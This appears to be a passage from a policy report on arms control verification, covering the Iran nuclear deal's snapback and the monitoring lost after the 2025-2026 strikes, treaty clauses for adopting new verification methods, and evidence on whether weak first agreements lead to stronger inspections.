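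The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return. Any of the five permanent members could veto that resolution, so one country could bring the sanctions back and Russia or China could not prevent this. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) notes that the negotiators intended this. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself.

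Snapback made the penalty far more credible than in most arms control agreements, but it had two weaknesses. Iran had stated in the text that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments, including monitoring, so using the penalty would probably end the inspections that had found the violation. Snapback also worked only against Iran. If another party restored sanctions, Iran's main remedy was to stop complying.

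### From withdrawal to war

President Trump announced on May 8, 2018, that the United States would leave the deal and restore its sanctions. He called the sunset provisions unacceptable. IAEA inspectors had been reporting that Iran was keeping within the main limits, and Iran continued to do so for about a year. From 2019 it exceeded them one after another. The withdrawal also left the Western members with four votes instead of five in disputes over access.

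On February 23, 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and its other monitoring commitments under the deal. Inspectors could still check declared uranium under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, and they saw Iran enrich some of it to 60 percent. The 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride that the deal allowed contain 202.8 kilograms of uranium. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated the stockpile at 9,874.9 kilograms, or

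9,874.9 / 202.8 ≈ 49 times the limit.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

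Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on August 28, less than two months before both Resolution 2231 and the snapback mechanism were due to expire. During the 30-day snapback period, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for new inspections. Russia and China proposed delaying the sanctions until April 18, 2026, but the Council rejected this on September 26, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The earlier resolutions took effect again on September 28, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

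Russia, China and Iran do not accept that the sanctions are back in force, a dispute described in the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). They argue that the three European countries had broken their own commitments and had not properly completed the dispute process, so the snapback was void and the resolution expired on October 18. The Europeans reply that they followed the procedure exactly. On November 20 the IAEA's Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

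The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. American officials said its draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The memorandum allowed 60 days for talks on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but Iran soon ruled out visits by UN inspectors to the bombed sites, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

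Iran still held that position in November, when it told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). It also objected to a US offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and noted that the IAEA saw no technical obstacle to inspections. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) adds that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

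### What inspectors lost

The IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", which The Korea Times (2026) explains as losing track of material after going too long without oversight. Inspectors rely on an unbroken chain of records, seals and cameras to connect today's stock to the last full measurement. Once that chain breaks, the last measurement shows only how much material was there when it was taken.

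The most worrying gap is in the uranium enriched to 60 percent. The agency's last estimate, for June 13, 2025, was 440.9 kilograms. At 60 percent, that contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for one bomb:

440.9 × 0.60 / 25 ≈ 10.6.

By November 2026 inspectors had gone 17 months without the monthly checks that this uranium normally requires. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but not what the vehicles carried.

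If Iran let inspectors back in, they could close much of this gap by weighing and sampling the uranium, but the bombing would make the result hard to interpret. If they found 400 kilograms, the missing 40.9 would contain about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, almost exactly enough for one bomb. Iran might say that the strikes had buried or scattered it. Inspectors would then have to search the rubble or accept not knowing whether Iran still had it.

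The gap in centrifuge records is older and harder to repair. The IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make, assemble and test centrifuges since February 2021, so it cannot estimate how many Iran has. Counting the machines at declared sites would not help much, because inspectors do not know how many Iran built. To find out, they would have to reconstruct years of production from Iranian records and interviews, with few independent ways to check them. Any machines they missed could be running at a secret plant.

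Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on June 13, the day the war began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Until 2021, Iran followed a rule requiring it to submit design information as soon as it decided to build a facility. If it had kept following that rule, the IAEA would probably have known the plant's location before the bombing.

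The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted that the IAEA could not draw a safeguards conclusion for 2025 about material at several Iranian facilities.

### How much of the failure was in the design

The expiry dates did not cause Iran's build-up. If the parties had kept to the deal, all the limits in the table would still have been in force when the bombing began in 2025, and the limit on enrichment level would have had more than five years to run. Iran accumulated its 60 percent uranium by breaking these limits, after the United States withdrew in 2018 and stopped providing the sanctions relief it had promised in return. Nobody can know how the deal would have worked after 2026 or 2031, so the main dispute about its expiry dates remains unsettled.

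The expiry dates still did some damage. They gave American opponents of the deal an argument for leaving it. Because snapback was due to expire in October 2025, the Europeans were also under pressure to use it that summer, only weeks after a war and while Iran was discussing the return of inspectors. Even if everyone had complied, snapback would have expired more than five years before the limits on enrichment level and stockpile. It would have been better for snapback to last as long as the limits it enforced.

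A more serious flaw was that the extra monitoring depended on the same bargain as the sanctions relief. When the relief stopped, Iran retaliated by restricting inspectors as well as by enriching more. If Iran had ratified the Additional Protocol earlier, restricting inspectors might have been harder, but probably not by much. On the same day that it restricted them, Iran also stopped following the rule on early design information, even though the IAEA considers that rule legally binding regardless of the deal.

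The 1974 safeguards agreement, which has no expiry date and does not depend on sanctions relief, survived the American withdrawal better than the deal did. Inspectors used it to measure Iran's declared uranium for more than four years after the deal's own monitoring ended, and lost that access only when the bombing began. Iran has since refused to restore access at the damaged sites, and the second attack made its fear of another attack more credible.

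## Treaty clauses that commit parties to new verification methods

The Iran deal set dates for monitoring methods that inspectors already had. Adoption clauses cover methods that do not exist yet or that the parties have not agreed on. Most only oblige states to keep talking or to study new technology, and each state can refuse the result. A few let an agency or a majority of members make changes that bind the rest, and these clauses have worked fastest.

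### Promises to keep negotiating

A promise in a treaty's preamble is the weakest kind, because a preamble states aims rather than duties. In the preamble to the 1963 test ban, the parties said they were determined to "continue negotiations" towards ending all tests. Eleven years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the first article of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* that they "shall continue their negotiations with a view toward achieving a solution" on ending underground tests. Neither treaty set a deadline. The comprehensive ban opened for signature in 1996, 33 years after the first promise and 22 years after the second.

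The 1974 treaty also contains a firmer promise. The treaty did not cover peaceful nuclear explosions, but it required the parties to negotiate and conclude a separate agreement on them "at the earliest possible time". The two governments signed one in less than two years. The wording may have helped, but the United States also had a strong reason to finish, because without the second agreement the Soviet Union could have set off an explosion of any size and called it peaceful.

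Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" towards nuclear disarmament. More than half a century later, the nuclear powers have not agreed to disarm, and no treaty limits the American and Russian long-range arsenals.

Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention has the best record of these promises. It committed the parties to "continue negotiations in good faith with a view to reaching early agreement" on banning chemical weapons. The Geneva talks lasted from 1972 to 1992, according to treaty notes on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 with a full inspection system. Article IX kept the subject on the agenda, but it probably deserves only a small part of the credit, because Moscow refused inspectors almost everywhere until the late 1980s.

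The article also covered only chemical weapons. The parties made no similar promise about verifying the biological ban, so the United States did not breach any treaty duty to negotiate when it rejected the draft protocol in 2001.

### What a duty to negotiate requires

If a treaty obliges its parties to negotiate on inspections, a party that rejects every proposal may not have broken the treaty. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, explained why in a case that Bolivia brought against Chile over access to the Pacific Ocean.

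In *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), the International Court of Justice held that states are normally free to start or end talks but can agree to be bound to negotiate. They must then enter negotiations and pursue them in good faith. The court drew on its earlier rulings to explain what that involves. In 1969 it had held that talks are not meaningful when a state "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification". In 2011 it added that each side should show reasonable regard for the other's interests. But in 2010 it had repeated a principle from 1931 that "an obligation to negotiate does not imply an obligation to reach an agreement".

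A government can therefore keep a promise to negotiate by attending, listening and seriously considering a change in its position, and then refuse.

Even this limited duty to negotiate exists only if the parties showed that they meant to be bound. Bolivia relied on almost a century of diplomatic exchanges to argue that Chile had such a duty, but the International Court of Justice's summary of *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean (Bolivia v. Chile)* records that none of Bolivia's legal arguments established one. In minutes from 1920, for example, Chile declared itself willing "to seek that Bolivia acquire its own access to the sea". The court considered such remarks politically significant but not binding, and the same minutes record Bolivia's own foreign minister stating that they created no rights or obligations. A clause in which states say they are "willing to discuss"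 new inspections would probably not create a duty either.

The International Court of Justice (1996) read one negotiation clause much more strictly. In an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, it found that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes "an obligation to achieve a precise result", which is nuclear disarmament. On this reading, the parties have to conclude negotiations as well as pursue them.

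Negotiators should not expect other clauses to get the same reading. The court also drew on UN General Assembly resolutions for its conclusion, as a speaker emphasised in remarks published by PNND, a network of legislators who support disarmament. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and thirty years after this one the nuclear powers have not concluded such a treaty. A duty to reach agreement is also hard to enforce because no state can conclude a treaty alone, and if the talks fail, each side can blame the other's terms.

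### Duties to examine new technology

The drafters of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty expected better sensors to appear. Under Article IV, reprinted in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2022), each party must cooperate in examining the "verification potential of additional monitoring technologies". The article's two examples are satellites and sensors that detect the electromagnetic pulse from an explosion. Parties must adopt the resulting measures only "when agreed".

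Who has to agree depends on the size of the change.

| Change | Who decides | Can one state block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Revising an operational manual, such as the one for seismic stations | The Executive Council, by two-thirds of its 51 members | No |
| Changing the number or location of stations | All parties, by not objecting within 90 days. If any party objects, the full conference decides, by two-thirds if it cannot reach consensus | Only a state directly affected, such as the host |
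| Adding a new kind of sensor | An amendment conference, by a majority with no votes against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify | Yes, any party |

The hardest procedure applies to exactly the changes that an adoption clause is meant to bring about. By NTI's count 178 states have ratified the treaty, and nine more must do so before it enters into force, which would make 187 parties. If each had only a 1 percent chance of voting against a new kind of sensor, independently of the others, the chance that none did would be

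0.99¹⁸⁷ ≈ 0.15.

Governments influence each other, so unanimity might be somewhat more likely than this, but one determined opponent would be enough to block the amendment. A state could also block it by voting in favour and then never ratifying it.

Nobody has tried to amend the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to add a new monitoring method, because parties can propose amendments only after the treaty enters into force, which it has not yet done. Its monitoring network still uses the four kinds of sensor that the negotiators chose in 1996.

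States can still use new technology of their own. The treaty allows each party to rely on national technical means. The American government's official analysis, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, interpreted this phrase to include reconnaissance satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations that a country owns and operates itself. A state could request an inspection based on what these sensors detected. Some governments opposed this during the negotiations because it favours countries with the best sensors. A country with a better satellite can use it immediately, while the other parties have no right to its data.

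The Chemical Weapons Convention places a similar duty on its inspection agency rather than on its members. Under Article VIII, the agency "shall consider measures to make use of advances in science and technology". The agency can meet this duty by studying a method and then rejecting it. A member has no formal veto over the study, but any new duties for members would still need the members' approval.

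### Commissions that can add measures

The United States and the Soviet Union set up joint commissions under some of their treaties to deal with problems as they arose. Under START I, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission could agree on "such additional measures as may be necessary" to make the treaty work better. It could also change the detailed verification rules without a new ratification, as long as the change did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. New START's commission had similar powers.

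These commissions mostly settled practical details of how inspections and data exchanges worked. A new right to enter a factory would have been a substantive change and would have needed an amendment. The commissions also needed both sides' agreement to do anything, and either side could block them by refusing to meet, as Russia did when it called off the meeting of November 2022.

A commission is still useful for adapting a method that the parties have already accepted. Under the 1990 protocol on nuclear test limits, a working group of the commission would draw up the schedule for monitoring each test, which negotiators could not have fixed years in advance.

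### Wording that admits later techniques

The 1971 model safeguards agreement leaves the list of inspection techniques open. It lets IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material, check instruments, use seals and cameras, and "use other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". A state that signs an agreement based on this text also accepts techniques developed after it signs.

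The IAEA's Board could approve environmental sampling in 1995 without asking each state. A state on the Board could oppose the method but could not veto it alone, and states outside the Board had no vote. A government could still argue that a technique went beyond its safeguards agreement.

The open wording was enough here because cotton swipes gave inspectors a new method in places they could already visit. Access to more places still required the Additional Protocol.

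### Changes that bind without ratification

The strongest working example is an environmental treaty, the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Signed in September 1987, it limits chemicals such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its drafters knew the science was incomplete, so they let the parties tighten the limits later through a procedure called adjustment.

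An adjustment begins with a scientific, environmental, technical and economic assessment. The secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Under the text published by METI, Japan's industry ministry, the parties must first make "every effort to reach agreement by consensus". Only as a last resort can they adopt the change by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

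The original rule also required that this majority represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. Countries that together used more than half could therefore block a change, no matter how many smaller users supported it. An amendment reproduced by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this condition with two separate majorities, one among developing countries that qualify for special treatment and one among all other parties.

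A decision to adjust the Montreal Protocol is "binding on all Parties", including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary circulates it. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the text. No legislature has to ratify the change, and a country that cannot accept it has to leave the treaty.

The parties first used this power in London on June 29, 1990. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) entered into force on March 7, 1991. The 1987 text had required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The London adjustments required them to stop by 2000, and a second set, adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992, brought the deadline forward to 1996.

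Some adjustments change a single number. HCFCs are less harmful chemicals that replaced CFCs for a time. The limit on a developed country's use of them was

limit = *x* percent of its 1989 CFC use + its 1989 HCFC use,

with all amounts weighted by how much damage each chemical does to ozone. In 1995 the parties reduced *x* from 3.1 to 2.8, as recorded in *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. For a country that had used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs and 2,000 tonnes of HCFCs, the limit fell from 5,100 tonnes to 4,800.

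The adjustment power has a limit much like the one in the test ban treaty. A vote can tighten controls on chemicals that the protocol already covers, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes that the Copenhagen meeting adopted both adjustments and an amendment.

The Montreal Protocol is better evidence that governments will accept binding votes than that they will accept inspections. Its adjustments limit how much of a chemical a country may make or use, but do not let foreign inspectors into its factories. Governments that accept being outvoted on refrigerants may still refuse to be bound by a vote to inspect their military sites.

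The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer example from arms control, though a small one. It has a simplified procedure for technical changes, similar to the one for moving test ban stations. In 2019 its members used this procedure to add the Novichok nerve agents to the list of chemicals under the strictest controls. They agreed by consensus, and the change took effect the next year without ratification. It extended existing declarations and inspections to more chemicals but introduced no new inspection method.

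### Why legislatures hold back

Legislators who ratify a treaty with a firm adoption clause approve inspections that nobody can yet describe. They cannot judge how much a future instrument would reveal about a company or a military base, what it would cost, or how often it would wrongly indicate a violation. Ratification is also usually their only vote on a treaty. If an international body can add methods afterwards, legislators lose the chance to reject them, and with it much of their influence over how their government negotiates.

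American legislators have been wary even when they could read the inspection rules in advance. In 1997 the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on the condition that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. A law passed the next year let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

Courts may object too. In 2006 a US appeals court ruled that American courts could not enforce as law the decisions that the Montreal Protocol's parties had made after ratification about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, partly because letting an international body make such law would raise constitutional problems. The case did not concern adjustments, but a clause that let a foreign majority add inspections would probably face a similar challenge.

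The test ban negotiators seem to have shared this caution. Their simplified procedure covers the monitoring stations and some voluntary measures but excludes the protocol's entire part about on-site inspections.

A treaty could reassure legislators by limiting which places inspectors may enter, how many visits they may make, and what information they may record under any future method. Legislators would then know the most they were agreeing to. But negotiators might set the wrong limits. Before 1991, for example, nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared material, while Iraq built its nuclear programme elsewhere.

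### Four parts of a clause that could bite

A clause would be much harder to evade if it specified a test the technology must pass, who judges the result, a deadline, and a consequence for refusal. No arms control clause described here combines all four in a way that would force an unwilling state to accept a new kind of inspection, but several treaties contain one or two.

Existing tests are vague. The comprehensive test ban requires a system "capable of meeting the verification requirements" when the treaty enters into force, but the American analysis points out that the treaty never quantifies those requirements. A usable test would give numbers. Suppose the parties want to be 95 percent confident that a method detects at least nine violations in ten. If one team stages violations and another tries to find them, the method would have to succeed in 29 independent trials without a miss,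 since

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

It would take 299 clean checks in a row to show with the same confidence that the method raises false alarms in no more than 1 percent of checks. The test should also cover how much secret information the method reveals, because otherwise a state could accept that the method works and still have a good reason to refuse it.

The choice of who judges a new method matters because a state that wants to avoid inspections can always say the technology isn't ready. If each party can decide for itself whether a method has passed, the clause is only a promise to negotiate. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lets its members set up a scientific advisory board of independent experts who serve "in their individual capacity", but the board can only advise. In a treaty between two rivals, the judges would probably need to include experts from other countries to break a tie.

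Phrases such as "at an early date" and "when appropriate" set no deadline. The test ban treaty's procedure for technical changes is better, because a recommended change takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. A reluctant government then has to oppose the change openly instead of letting discussion continue without a decision.

The consequence of refusing a new verification method should leave a party worse off than accepting it would. The Montreal Protocol did this by making its 50 percent cut the default. The cut would apply unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise, so opponents could not block it by delaying.

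The 1990 protocol on nuclear test limits included such a clause for muffled explosions. A country could carry out a test above 35 kilotons in a cavity larger than 20,000 cubic metres (roughly a sphere 34 metres across) "only if the Parties agree on verification measures". A country that wanted one of these hard-to-monitor tests therefore had to offer monitoring or give up the test. The rule came too late to affect testing in the Soviet Union, which had already held its last test. It also let the other side block a test by rejecting every reasonable offer, a risk that an independent judge could reduce.

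Even a clause with all four parts could not keep a state in a treaty it wanted to leave. Both the threshold treaty and the comprehensive ban let a party withdraw on six months' notice if it alone decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government that thinks a new inspection method would harm it more than losing the treaty would can withdraw before inspectors use the method.

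## Do weak first agreements lead to stronger monitoring?

Monitoring improved after signature in all seven cases, although for biological weapons the improvement was only a set of voluntary declarations. Inspectors gained new access to another country's territory in four cases: the threshold test ban, the missile treaties, nuclear safeguards and the Iran deal. By late 2026, they were still using that access in only one of the four, nuclear safeguards.

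| Case | Monitoring at the start | Added later | Years taken | What prompted it | Whose consent | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Each side's own sensors | Satellites to detect tests in space, better seismology | Under 1 for the first satellites | An American research programme already under way | Nobody's | In force, no inspectors |
| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | Seismic stations abroad | Yield measurement at the test site | 16 | American demands, then Gorbachev's cooperation | Both governments and legislatures | In force, but neither side tests |
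| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | A prototype seismic network | 307 certified facilities | About 30, unfinished | The treaty's own plan | Each host for its stations, 44 named states for inspections | Network running, no right to inspect |
| Missile treaties, 1972 | Satellites | Inspectors at missile sites | 15 | Gorbachev's change of policy | Both governments and legislatures | Last treaty expired |
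| Nuclear safeguards, 1971 | Accounting for declared material | Swipe samples, then wider access | 24 and 26 | Iraq's secret programme | IAEA Board for samples, each state for access | Wider access in most states |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | None | Voluntary declarations | 14 | Suspicions of Soviet cheating | All parties | No inspectors |
| Iran deal, 2013 | Daily access to enrichment plants | Tracking of ore and centrifuge parts | 2 | Sanctions relief | Iran and six powers | No access to bombed sites |

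Monitoring improved fastest when it needed no other country's permission, as with the American satellites of 1963. When the Soviet Union had to open its territory, the change took 15 years in one case and 16 in the other. These cases are hardly independent, because both changes came under Gorbachev. Iran accepted more inspection within about two years, but its acceptance depended on sanctions relief.

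### What an early agreement can pass on

People who favour signing early expect an agreement to produce data, institutions, shared methods and trust, all of which could make later monitoring easier.

Data can build up while a weak agreement is in force, as happened when American funding improved seismology after the 1963 test ban. But under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union went twelve years without exchanging calibration data. An early agreement produces useful data only if the parties can collect it themselves or are required to share it.

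Institutions give somebody the job of improving the monitoring. The IAEA's Board could approve swipe samples without asking each state, but New START's joint commission could do nothing once Russia refused to meet. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. They found that parties to two-country treaties inspected each other 95 percent of the time, while in treaties with many members, an organisation's inspectors did the inspecting 47 percent of the time. Two rivals therefore rarely create a body that can act when one of them objects.

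Shared methods helped most with the comprehensive test ban, whose monitoring network came largely from the Group of Scientific Experts. That group worked under a standing conference, which shows that experts can develop methods together without first having a weak treaty. Its success also depended on governments eventually wanting the result. The expert study of biological weapons in the early 1990s has still not led to inspections.

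The clearest case of growing trust is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Afterward, the United States softened its charge of Soviet cheating and ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. But the United States later left the nuclear deal with Iran despite good inspection reports.

Doubt about a rival's intentions may do more than trust to bring in inspectors, as Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. On this account, a government that is sure its rival would cheat signs nothing. If political change in the rival country makes it less sure, a deal becomes worth trying, but only with intrusive monitoring. Friendly governments that become less sure of each other write down restraints they had observed informally and add some light reporting.

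Vaynman argues that states agree to inspections when a rival is changing politically, and that years of good conduct under a weak treaty matter less. The INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles fits this account. At a meeting with Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been asking how Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal might affect American policy. Nuclear safeguards fit less well, because the discovery of cheating in Iraq prompted wider inspections, not political upheaval in the states that then accepted them.

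### How weak monitoring persists

The opposite view is that a weak first agreement causes lock-in, meaning that it removes the pressure or the means to improve monitoring.

A partial agreement can relieve public pressure, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did by reducing fallout. But demand for verification continued after the Biological Weapons Convention, since its parties later spent years negotiating a protocol to add it.

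An existing treaty also lets opponents of stronger monitoring defend the current terms. The United States could reject the proposed verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and still point to the convention's ban on the weapons. Brazil can refuse an Additional Protocol because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require one. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop the IAEA from introducing swipe samples.

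Opponents can also use weak monitoring as a reason for delay, most clearly under the threshold treaty. According to van der Vink and Paine, White House officials privately told *Scientific American* that they wanted to create "the appearance of progress toward a test ban" and so draw attention away from the ban's real supporters. The American government also refused to publish yields of past Soviet tests that Moscow had allowed it to release. Outside scientists could have used those figures to check the official estimates.

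Some chances for stronger monitoring were missed because of outside events rather than tactics. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and Moscow agreed a few months later. By then the Soviet Union had intervened in Afghanistan, and new American export controls blocked shipment of the equipment.

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley summarises, argues that technical evidence only narrows the range of reasonable positions. Officials then decide how much risk to accept, and some use real uncertainty to get the answer they want. In the dispute over muffled tests, for example, opponents of a full ban assumed that a cheater would find suitable rock, dig a cavity unnoticed and contain every trace, while supporters stressed how difficult this would be.

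Uncertainty can also speed up reform, as it did after 1991, when governments knew that inspectors had missed a large programme in Iraq and could be missing others. The difference was probably that few governments wanted to protect what the inspectors had missed, whereas parts of the American government wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons.

Sceptics of arms control describe another kind of lock-in, in which governments stop enforcing an agreement in order to preserve it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington "is loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance". The confidential notes about radioactive venting after 1963 support this view. But the Reagan administration publicly charged, on weak evidence, that Moscow had probably broken the threshold treaty.

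### Inspectors who learn too much

A rival may refuse inspectors even if it intends to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the other side could exploit it in a war. Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a deal without inspectors can hold if

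[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × W − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the other side can offer for compliance, *W* is what the cheater gains from having the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of the effort. The cheater loses *S* if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because its new weapons then become known.

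Suppose, in invented units, that λ is 0.1, *S* is 10, *W* is 60 and *k* is 1. The deal then holds only if τ is at least 0.44, so satellites that detect 30 percent of secret efforts cannot support it, but inspectors who detect 60 percent could. If those inspectors also learned how to attack the country they inspect successfully, however, their government might prefer attacking to keeping the deal.

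Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain when monitoring gets stronger. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks produced SALT I in 1972, because satellites had meanwhile made missile numbers easier to monitor without exposing anything else. The INF Treaty needed inspectors, so negotiators reduced what inspectors could learn. The United States dropped its demand for access to almost any site and designed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing its technical details. Soviet leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

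In Iraq, the trade-off got worse as inspections became more intrusive. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed between 1991 and 2003 were to sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces or the security office that guarded him, which was also responsible for concealing Iraq's weapons programmes. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

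The trade-off is harder to avoid when a military technology also has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study such technologies in *Dual Use Deception*. Daley explains that inspection is harder when the two uses look alike and when the technology is spread through ordinary industry. Fermenters have both problems, as did aircraft in the 1920s. The great powers limited battleships, which spies could see under construction for years, but could not agree on limits for air forces, because a civilian aircraft factory could switch to making bombers.

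Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off also explains domestic opposition, since neither side will accept the inspections that would satisfy the other's hawks. The threshold treaty is hard to explain that way, because the 12 seismic stations that the White House rejected in 1987 would have been in the Soviet Union and would have revealed little about American weapons. Gallagher's account, in which officials choose the verification standard they need, fits this episode better.

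### What 31 scores can show

The most systematic comparison of verification rules is the 2026 scoring by Wan and colleagues at Uppsala University. They rated 31 agreements on six features:

- the number of monitoring mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections start automatically
- provisions on national technical means
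- how many stages of a weapon's life the monitoring covers

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each had a weight of 2.0. Automatic inspections and coverage had weights of 1.5, and the remaining features had lower weights.

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored an average of 13.97 points higher on a 100-point scale, but there were many exceptions. The four highest-scoring agreements were START I, New START (56.84), the INF Treaty (53.74) and the Iran deal (48.82). Wan and colleagues credit "political symmetry" for the top scores, because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand inspections from each other. That explanation fits the Iran deal poorly, since only Iran accepted the new inspections.

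The scores come from a two-day research workshop. The weights are judgements, so an online tool lets readers change them. The scores also measure a treaty's provisions rather than how they were carried out, so New START scores 56.84 even though nobody inspected a base under it after March 2020.

The scoring compares treaties with one another and does not follow any treaty over time, which is its main limitation for judging whether monitoring grows stronger. The missile treaties at least form a sequence. The INF Treaty of 1987 scored 53.74, START I of 1991 scored 58.69 and New START of 2010 scored 56.84. SALT had relied on satellites, so most of the increase came in one jump in 1987, and the scores then stayed almost level for more than twenty years. Steady learning from one treaty to the next would have produced a more gradual rise.

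### Agreements that start soft

The closest thing to a direct test of whether weak agreements grow stronger comes from environmental treaties. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, examined the theory that states should begin with a soft agreement and let shared information and discussion change their preferences. Such an agreement is open to almost every state, requires little of its members, uses near-unanimity for decisions and avoids penalties. From 50 environmental agreements, Downs and colleagues picked 14 of this kind and compared them with seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement.

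Nearly a third of the soft agreements had apparently achieved nothing. The typical strict agreement had changed its members' behaviour by 53 percent more than the typical soft one, on what Downs calls a crude scale. Membership of the strict agreements also grew by an average of 308 percent.

This is only limited evidence against soft starts. The study covered just 21 agreements and measured enforcement, not monitoring, and most of the soft agreements did achieve something. Rivals in an arms race also cannot easily adopt the alternative of leaving out the difficult states, because, as Downs acknowledges, a security agreement without them may accomplish almost nothing.

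Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, explain why deeper agreements need more enforcement. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A cut of 5 percent holds if each country would punish cheating for two periods, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. The history of trade agreements fits this. Under the old trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments agreed to much freer trade in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement by making rulings stand unless every member rejected them.

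Agreements on military exercises in Europe provide a short test closer to arms control. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states promised to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. They could invite observers but did not have to. The promise was not legally binding, and the states decided everything by consensus, so this was a soft agreement of the kind Downs examined.

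It became much stronger. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, the same states lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and doubled the notice to 42 days. They also accepted up to three short-notice inspections a year, which the host could not refuse. The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of data on forces and visits to check the data, and the 1992 version lowered the threshold again, to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks.

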